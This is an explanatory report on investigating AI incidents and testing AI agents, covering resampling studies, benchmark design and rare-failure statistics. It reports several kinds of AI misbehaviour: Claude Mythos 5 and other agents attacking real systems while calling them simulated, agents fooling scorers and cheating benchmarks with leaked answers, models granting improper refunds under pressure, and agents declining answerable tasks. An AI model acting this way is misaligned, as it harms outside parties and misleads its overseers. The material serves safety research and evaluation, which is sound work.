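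The stated terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic are broader. In September 2026, Anthropic said that METR could examine transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's four incidents and that employees could share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design.

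METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but neither shows how those terms work in an incident investigation. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and had only the company's internal risk report as evidence. Anthropic made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

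That right to disclose is valuable, but it does not let outsiders check the findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" about METR's November work and accepted that this made it harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help other developers speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

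### Why a replay can differ from the original

METR and Redwood could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could read what those agents had done but could not rerun them to see if they would do the same again.

Even with the model available, an exact replay is difficult. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the highest-scoring token instead of picking one at random, but the same input can still give different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces these differences to rounding.

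Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was too small to change the stored sum. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which it adds numbers for each request. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single customer can see or control. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks first, and all the later text then builds on a different token.

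tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and received 80 different outputs, which first diverged at around token 103. When the company changed the software to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. This change makes the model run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of about 34% for LMSYS's version, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version.

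Even a small chance of divergence at each action makes an exact replay of a long run unlikely. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. If each had a 99.9% chance of coming out the same, a full replay would match the original only 15% of the time. Websites and databases also change, so the model's tools may return different results. Investigators can feed the model the recorded results instead, but the log has no results for requests that the original run didn't make.

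Exact replay would be most useful for checking the record itself. If a supplier had secretly swapped in a cheaper model, an auditor could run the approved model on the logged input and compare the replies. With ordinary servers, a different reply is only weak evidence of a swap, because the same model can give different replies to the same input. Investigators looking for a cause do not need an exact match, because they want to know how often the model would take the same action and what would make it more or less likely to do so.

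### Restarting a run with one detail changed

Suppose the furniture shop's agent paid a refund after the tracking tool returned the entry for somebody else's parcel. The transcript shows only one outcome, so an investigator can't tell from it whether the payment was nearly certain or a fluke. Using a method called resampling, the investigator can restart the model 100 times from the point just before the payment, then another 100 times with the correct entry in place of the wrong one. If the agent pays in 90 of the first set and 10 of the second, the wrong entry made a large difference. If it pays in 90 of the first and 88 of the second, the investigator should look for another cause.

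Anthropic used resampling when it reassessed its incidents in September 2026. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures and had written that Claude apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. It based this explanation on Claude's visible reasoning, in which Claude regularly called the internet simulated. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

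The reassessment focused on Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Separate copies of the model, shown one tool output at a time, judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, and nobody had asked the model this during the run. But failure to consider the question accounts for less than half of the difference, since the model had ignored it for only 27% of the outputs and had described 72% as part of a simulation.

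Anthropic then changed details near the points where the model took harmful actions or committed itself to them.

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the system was real | Wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
| Added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of reruns |
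| Added a reminder of the task's scope as the last item in context | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |
| Added no reminder | Never stopped |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. Instead, it wrote about its doubts much more often but attacked at the same rate. The second row shows that the model was not completely indifferent to real targets. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, by which it means that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

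Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own continued activity overrode the scope reminder. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model gives more weight to recent text of any kind. Either way, a rule stated once at the start of a long task may have little effect hundreds of actions later. A shop that wants its agent to respect a limit should repeat the limit just before the relevant action or, better, have the payment tool enforce it.

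Resampling also changed how another incident looked. An internal research model had broken into outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. The transcript reads as if the model noticed its mistake and behaved well. When researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the reruns that continued would have kept going however long they ran, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

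The same model always stopped within four turns of its target going offline if its instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty. The lack of such an exit therefore contributed to the incident, and the company can correct that more easily than a model's reasoning. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. The attack went ahead significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. The same kind of configuration mistake had exposed all these models to the internet, but they attacked for somewhat different reasons.

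Investigators can also keep the transcript the same and change the model. In July, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore does not explain the attack.

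In its own experiments on that incident, AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its earlier actions and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. This result is worse than Anthropic's, where an outright statement stopped the upload. That statement may have worked because it came in the latest tool output rather than in a summary, but the incidents differ in too many other ways to be sure.

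Anthropic describes several limits of the method. Inserted text and simulated tool results never reproduce the original setting exactly, so the model may behave differently. A rerun from midway also starts with everything the model has already done, so some of the harmful behaviour may just continue an earlier pattern. Other models classified most of the results, and researchers could not check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a model that grades too strictly or too leniently will probably distort both conditions in the same direction.

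None of these experiments shows why training produced a model that reasons this way. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and did not find one. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from training but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced it, which suggests a remedy but does not identify the cause. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although it published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could test its analysis.

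### Visible reasoning as evidence of a cause

Anthropic still trusts visible reasoning and the model's answers to later questions more than any other evidence, partly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In July, the reasoning showed what the model planned, which obstacles it met and where it first considered that the internet might be real. The mistake was to accept the model's stated belief as the reason for its actions.

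Text that an agent needs to do its work is better evidence than text that justifies the work. If the refund agent writes that the order is 25 days old and then applies the 30-day rule, an investigator can check the number against the order and see if the decision follows from it. If the agent writes that the customer seems honest, the investigator can't tell whether that affected the payment. Resampling can also help show whether reasoning text affected an action. In Anthropic's tests, inserting a statement that the situation was real into the internal research model's reasoning made it stop every time, while inserting a statement that the situation was simulated made it never stop. The reasoning text clearly affected that model's actions, but Mythos 5's actions mostly stayed the same when its stated view changed.

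Answers to later questions need the same caution. Researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the upload, but in only about 15% by action 250 and close to none for a long stretch later. An investigator who asked only once, late in the run, would have got the wrong impression. The model also admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

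A stated motive is more credible when several records agree. METR concluded that agents wanted to fool the scorer based on their private reasoning, their messages to one another, and hundreds of work assignments aimed at that goal. A single agent might have given a misleading account of its motives, but it is hard to see why hundreds would have written the same one and then acted on it for days.

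This kind of evidence may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described visible reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to detect intent to misbehave, and warned that developers' choices could weaken it. In May 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight methods, including reading visible reasoning, still largely worked, but identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

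If investigators learn less from visible reasoning, they will depend more on records of actions and on resampling, which requires a working copy of the model. OpenAI had good reason to deactivate and encrypt a model whose agents had attacked another company. But it could keep such a model in an isolated system where investigators can restart it from recorded transcripts, with simulated tools and no internet connection.

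## Testing a system when the right answer is not fully specified

Investigators of a crash or a break-in already know that the outcome was wrong, but a test team has to judge each outcome, and for many inputs nobody has written down the right one. If a customer asks the furniture shop's refund agent for money back on day 31, the 30-day rule determines the answer. If the customer sends a photograph of a scratch that may have happened in the courier's van or in the customer's hallway, two experienced employees could disagree about whether to give a refund.

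Software testers call this the oracle problem because they lack a dependable oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that testers of learned systems often define correct behaviour statistically instead of as a single expected value.

### Substitutes for a known answer

The most direct remedy is to have people work out the answers in advance. The shop could ask staff to decide each of 500 old claims, then keep this "held-out" data away from anyone who trains the model or writes its instructions. Otherwise, developers may adjust the agent until it handles those 500 claims and little else. Two employees should label each claim independently. If they agree on only 90% of the claims, the gap between an agent that scores 91% and one that scores 94% may depend on whose labels the team used.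 Labelling is also slow, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists the manual effort it takes among the main limits of testing.

A metamorphic test works without a known answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then checks the relation between the two outputs. For example, changing a customer's name from Anna Schmidt to Mehmet Yilmaz must not change a refund agent's decision. The tester can check this without knowing whether the customer deserved a refund. The tester has to change the name in the order database as well as in the message, because the agent may correctly refuse a refund if the names don't match.

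Because the agent's output varies between runs, one changed decision is weak evidence that the name caused the change. The team might run 400 borderline claims under both names and get different decisions on 40 of them. It should also run the claims twice under the same name. If the decisions differ on 38 claims in that comparison, the name barely affects how often decisions change, but it may still affect who benefits. If Anna got the refund in 31 of the 40 claims where the decision differed between names, and Mehmet in 9, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 1,500 such tests.

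The shop can write many such relations. For example, moving the order date further back should never turn a refusal into a payment, and raising the price above $500 should always bring in an employee. Metamorphic tests find inconsistencies but miss errors that the agent makes consistently, so an agent that refuses everybody still passes the name test.

Differential testing runs two or more systems on the same input and flags disagreements for closer review. *DeepXplore* (2017), a program for testing neural networks, altered images until at least one of several similarly trained networks gave a different answer from the others. The shop could run 2,000 old requests through the current and new versions of its agent. If the decisions differ on 60, staff need to read only those 60, though this won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

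*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) recommends replaying logged conversations in this way because some failures appear only in realistic conversations. It also calls the method reactive and suggests combining it with invented, deliberately difficult cases. As in the replay of an incident, the log has no reply when the new agent asks a question that the original agent did not.

A simulated customer can answer whatever the agent asks. Simulation also helps with the oracle problem because the tester invents the hidden facts. For example, the tester can decide that the table broke on the customer's stairs, then check whether the agent pays the claim. But simulated customers may be more patient or more honest than real ones, and the agent may notice it is being tested.

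Testers can draw scenarios from existing rules and records. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes TARGET, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language. Conventional software checks the translation and builds driving scenarios from it, so the same rule supplies both the test and the oracle. Another system, SAFE, extracts the participants, their movements and the conditions from crash reports, then recreates or varies the crash in a simulator. Zheng and colleagues insist that other software must check whatever the language model proposes. The shop could similarly draw scenarios from its refund policy and complaints file.

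Some qualities, such as whether a refusal was clear and courteous, need a human or model grader with a rubric. A model grader is itself a learned system, so it also needs testing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends refining the rubric on one set of transcripts and comparing the grader's judgments with people's on another. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses several reviewer models and treats their disagreements as a sign that the rubric is unclear. It found that reviewers spotted improper solutions more reliably when they had the intended solution to compare with.

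### Coverage

A team also has to decide whether its tests are varied enough. In ordinary code, testers often count the branches that their tests execute. A function that pays up to day 30 and refuses afterwards has two branches, and tests on day 10 and day 45 execute both. That gives 100% branch coverage, but neither test would reveal whether the programmer had accidentally excluded day 30. Coverage is more useful when it is low. If the team had tested only day 10, coverage would be 50%, and the team could see that it had never tested a refusal.

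This count says almost nothing about a neural network, because nearly every input passes through the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* therefore counted neurons, the network's small computing units, instead of branches:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test / all neurons

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a network of six neurons to show how coverage depends on the chosen threshold. For the same input, four neurons exceed a threshold of 0 (67% coverage), but only one exceeds 0.75 (17%).

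Published coverage figures vary just as widely. In *DeepXplore*, a full test set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%, and adds that unusual behaviour still appeared after that. Different thresholds and networks may explain the gap, in which case a coverage percentage means little unless both are reported with it.

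Harel-Canada and colleagues studied whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They took two standard methods for making adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered to cause an error, and added a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites containing more than 200,000 images, using eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding defects in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural images, which matters because a failure on an image that no camera would take is a weak reason to change a car. They warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but do not call the measure useless.

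Researchers have proposed many refinements. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count the sections that tests reach. Others track the most active neurons in each layer, or measure how far the network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to training data. NLC, introduced in 2023, measures how much the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. It did better than earlier measures in its inventors' experiments.

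*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC lacks properties that testers expect of any coverage measure. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger test suite gets a worse score. To avoid this, NLC's inventors ignored any test that lowers the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

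Coverage measures have not worked much better on language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the measures mainly detect that an input is new. They were better at tracking the variety of a test suite, succeeding in 26 of 33 set-ups under one definition of variety and 30 under another. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 4.56% more error-causing inputs according to the paper's abstract, and 3.35% more according to its introduction. Either gain is small for a method that has to record the activity of every neuron, and the models that run today's agents have far more neurons than BERT.

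Zheng and colleagues would count situations and hazards instead. For the refund agent, a team could list five kinds of claim, four states of delivery, three price bands and three kinds of customer behaviour, which make 180 combinations. If that is too many, the team can include every pair of values at least once, which takes at least 20 tests. Input Domain Coverage is a similar measure that uses features software finds in the data, and Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with finding faults. An advantage of a list written by people is that a manager can read it and notice a gap. But the team can cover its whole list and still miss a situation that nobody put on it, such as the six-week wait for a table.

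### How a test for an agent works

A test for an agent starts with an environment, which for the refund agent would be a copy of the order database and a payment tool that moves no real money. The team adds a task, such as helping a simulated customer who has a broken table and follows instructions on how to behave. When the conversation ends, software compares the state of the database with the correct state. This end-state check is a stronger oracle than the agent's closing message, because an agent can tell a customer that the money is on its way without having issued the refund.

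TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, follows this pattern with 50 customer service tasks. A language model plays the passenger, and the agent must look up and change bookings while following a written policy. The benchmark's usual score is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for one task is

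C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, only 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain no failure, so pass^5 is 22%.

An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs on every task therefore scores about 22%. An agent that always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on two also succeeds in 80% of its runs, but its pass^5 is 80%. The shop could use the second agent safely by sending the two kinds of claim it fails on to staff. How many runs a team needs to rule out rare failures is a separate statistical question.

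An end-state check does not cover how the agent reached that state. Unless it includes the order of events, it cannot distinguish an agent that pays $620 and gets the employee's approval afterwards from one that waits for approval, because both leave the same final records. A score can also hide differences between failures. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while trying to complete the task.

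### What transcripts reveal about scores

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used Docent, Transluce's log-reading tool, to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts, instruction violations and technical obstacles.

Some scores were too high. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent had found the benchmark's published answers. On two other benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass. The most serious leak was in the official software for TAU-bench, where the worked examples in one agent's instructions included actual tasks from the test. The team noticed only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

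Other scores were too low. Agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found the right information but declined to answer because they were not sure it was enough. Across the three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacles did not necessarily cause those failures, since agents can recover from them. People checked only the transcripts that Docent had flagged, so the true number of shortcuts may be higher than the number counted.

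CAISI searched its own old transcripts for cheating and published the results in December 2025. Human reviewers confirmed each successful case.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 40 | GPT-5 three times and o3 once, with answers found online |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 498 | o3 twice, after reading a later version of the code; o4-mini five times, with changes that passed the tests but did not properly fix the fault |
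| CVE-Bench (exploiting a known security flaw) | 15 | Several models, by causing the required effect without using the flaw |

The numbers are small, but their effect on a score depends on the size of the benchmark. Five improper passes in 498 tasks raise o4-mini's score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, a loophole in a single task can raise a score by almost seven points. CAISI warns that its logs covered different models and numbers of attempts for different benchmarks, and that its search may have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in its Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a secret answer without solving the puzzle, but none succeeded.

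CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or could have known better. This definition suits measurement, because a score that includes looked-up answers does not measure how well the model solves new problems. It would be an unfair way to judge the model's conduct, and some of CAISI's instructions were poor. CAISI had not told models to avoid published solutions on Cybench. On CVE-Bench, it forbade them to look up any further details of the vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the source code reasonable.

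CAISI has since rewritten the rules, taken its coding tests offline and limited its security tests to approved websites. It also recommends extra checks that the agent cannot see. Blocking the internet also prevents legitimate uses, such as reading documentation. When Scale AI blocked access to a site that hosted many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. Most of that drop probably came from losing access to leaked answers, but some may have come from losing useful material.

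### Impossible tasks and wrong marks

Cheating is easy to recognise on a task that nobody can complete as instructed, because any pass must break the instructions. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic used this principle to build impossible versions of common benchmarks. According to CAISI, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The shop could ask its agent to refund an order that does not exist and accept only a report that it cannot find the order.

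If the developers do not know that a task is impossible, honest agents score worse on the test than dishonest ones. Such faulty tasks contributed to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They also seem common in respected benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues examined TAU-bench Airline using results from 13 models and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated passenger ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading.

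Removing the flawed half of the tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Agents therefore averaged only 1.6% on the flawed half, which means they almost never passed those tasks consistently. The corrected average may be slightly too high, because the team began by looking for tasks that nearly all agents failed, especially the more capable ones. That method is better at finding good answers marked wrong than bad answers marked right. But people checked every task afterwards, and a reference answer that contradicts the policy is an error however it was found.

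The corrected score still didn't show how often an agent gave in to pressure to break policy. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated passenger pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A shop that chose between them on pass^5 alone could lose a lot of money to persistent customers.

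Grading software can also be wrong when the task is sound. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that caused HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Errors that inflate scores attract less attention because few people investigate a pass. In one study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests. A team should therefore read a random sample of passes as well as the surprising failures.

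### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119, but most of it is unfinished. Part 2, an overview published in November 2025, explains how to apply an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It takes a risk-based approach, in which a system's risks determine which tests to run. For the refund agent, this would mean testing payments more thoroughly than greetings.

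Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC group these together as "verification and validation analysis" and treat them as a complement to testing. National bodies voted on a final draft between July and September 2025, but in October the draft went back to the committee. In the draft, the committee acknowledges the oracle problem, which is that it can be hard to know in advance what result a test should have. For example, developers have tested self-driving cars among human drivers, but the right result may be harder to specify as more cars drive themselves.

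The parts most relevant to current language models are at an earlier stage. DIN, the German standards institute, lists Part 7, on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), as a project that began in April 2025 (*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). Part 8 covers generative systems that take and return text. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed it and that the committee considered it at a meeting in April 2026. ISO/IEC list it as an approved project with a working-group draft. Its scope fits a chatbot better than an agent that can pay out money, so the shop may still have to design its own end-state checks once Part 8 is finished.

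### What a test report needs to record

Many disputes about scores arise from unrecorded details, such as the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around the model). In Kapoor and colleagues' results on CORE-Bench Hard, a scaffold built for the benchmark beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons using the same models. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

| What to record | Why others need it |
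|---|---|
| Exact model version, supplier, settings and date | Kapoor and colleagues found that some suppliers change a model without changing its name |
| Scaffold version, with all prompts and tools | The same model can score differently with another scaffold |
| Starting state of the environment, including internet access | Agents may find answers online |
| Task version, exclusions and the reason for each | Excluding 25 flawed tasks nearly doubled the scores on TAU-bench Airline |
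| Runs per task, and limits on time, tokens and cost | A tight limit turns slow successes into failures |
| Labels or rubric, the grader's input and each decision | Others can mark the same runs again |
| Transcripts, and how the team reviewed them | Others can look for leaks and shortcuts |

A benchmark's official instructions can omit important details. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which setting to use, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the other evaluators had published.

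Publishing a full record of tasks and solutions can leak answers to the next agent tested, so CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and sharing solutions only on request. Published transcripts can remain useful after a test is over. When users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could see later changes to the code they were repairing, they used transcripts already published with the leaderboard to work out how much the leak had affected its results.

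## How many tests support a claim about rare failures

Suppose the furniture shop runs 30,000 test claims through its refund agent and the agent handles every one correctly. An agent that fails on average once in 100,000 claims would still get through a test of this size without an error about three times in four. The shop therefore can't show that the failure rate is zero, but it can work out which rates are too high to fit the result.

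### The zero-failure bound

If the agent fails on each claim with probability *p*, it handles *n* independent claims without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The shop chooses a small probability *a*, usually 5%, and excludes every *p* that would make a clean run no more likely than *a*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ *a*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(*a*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the number of clean tests the shop needs is about

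*n* = ln(1/*a*) / *p*

For *a* = 5%, ln(1/*a*) is almost exactly 3. The shop therefore needs about 30,000 clean tests to exclude failure rates of 1 in 10,000 or more at 95% confidence, and about 46,000 at 99%. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more would pass all 30,000 tests at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

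If the shop wants to allow one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the left side:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ *a*

Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 tests, and allowing two raises it to 63,000. The shop should decide in advance how many failures to allow. If it stops after 30,000 clean tests but continues to 47,000 whenever it sees one failure, an agent that fails on exactly one in 10,000 claims has a nearly 8% chance of passing.

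A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be acceptable for one shop, but it means 100 failures a day for a supplier whose agents handle a million claims a day. The table assumes that each test uses 28,000 tokens, as in the earlier refund example, and that a million tokens cost a dollar.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate | Model cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
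| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day | $84 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day | $840 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 a day | $84,000 |
| 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion | 1 a year | $31 million |

A large supplier could pay even the last of these bills, but it would probably find it harder to invent 1.1 billion realistic claims and mark the results.

### Failure rates in aviation

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation for civil transport aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing by testing, at 95% confidence, that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of operation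 without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) start from an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

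Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the required testing time enough. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

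Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by combining programs. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system acts on the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish this independence without the testing it is supposed to replace. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same objection applies when a supplier's agent makes a wrong payment request in 1 of 1,000 tasks and its checking model misses 1 in 1,000 wrong requests. The supplier can claim a combined rate of one in a million only if the checker is no more likely to miss this agent's wrong requests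 than other wrong requests.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Refund agents partly fit this exception, because a supplier can run thousands of copies at once. The aviation results therefore don't prove that testing can never establish a low failure rate, but they show how quickly the amount of testing grows with each further tenfold reduction in that rate.

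As Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, aviation guidance sets numerical failure targets for hardware. For conventional software, it avoids the calculation by prescribing how rigorously developers must work, depending on how much harm a failure could do. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components as well.

### Deaths on the road

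Fatal road crashes are common enough that testing against the human rate is conceivable. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. US crashes kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to cover without a death to support the claim at 95% confidence, which is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

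Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That works out to about 3 such crashes instead of 58. A count as low as 3 could be partly luck, but the reduction is probably still between 85% and 99%.

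This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths, which Waymo's headline comparison combines with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. A record with no deaths would therefore only come close to the 95% level, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate may also be the wrong standard, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets in its own cities. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because they cover only pre-mapped urban roads.

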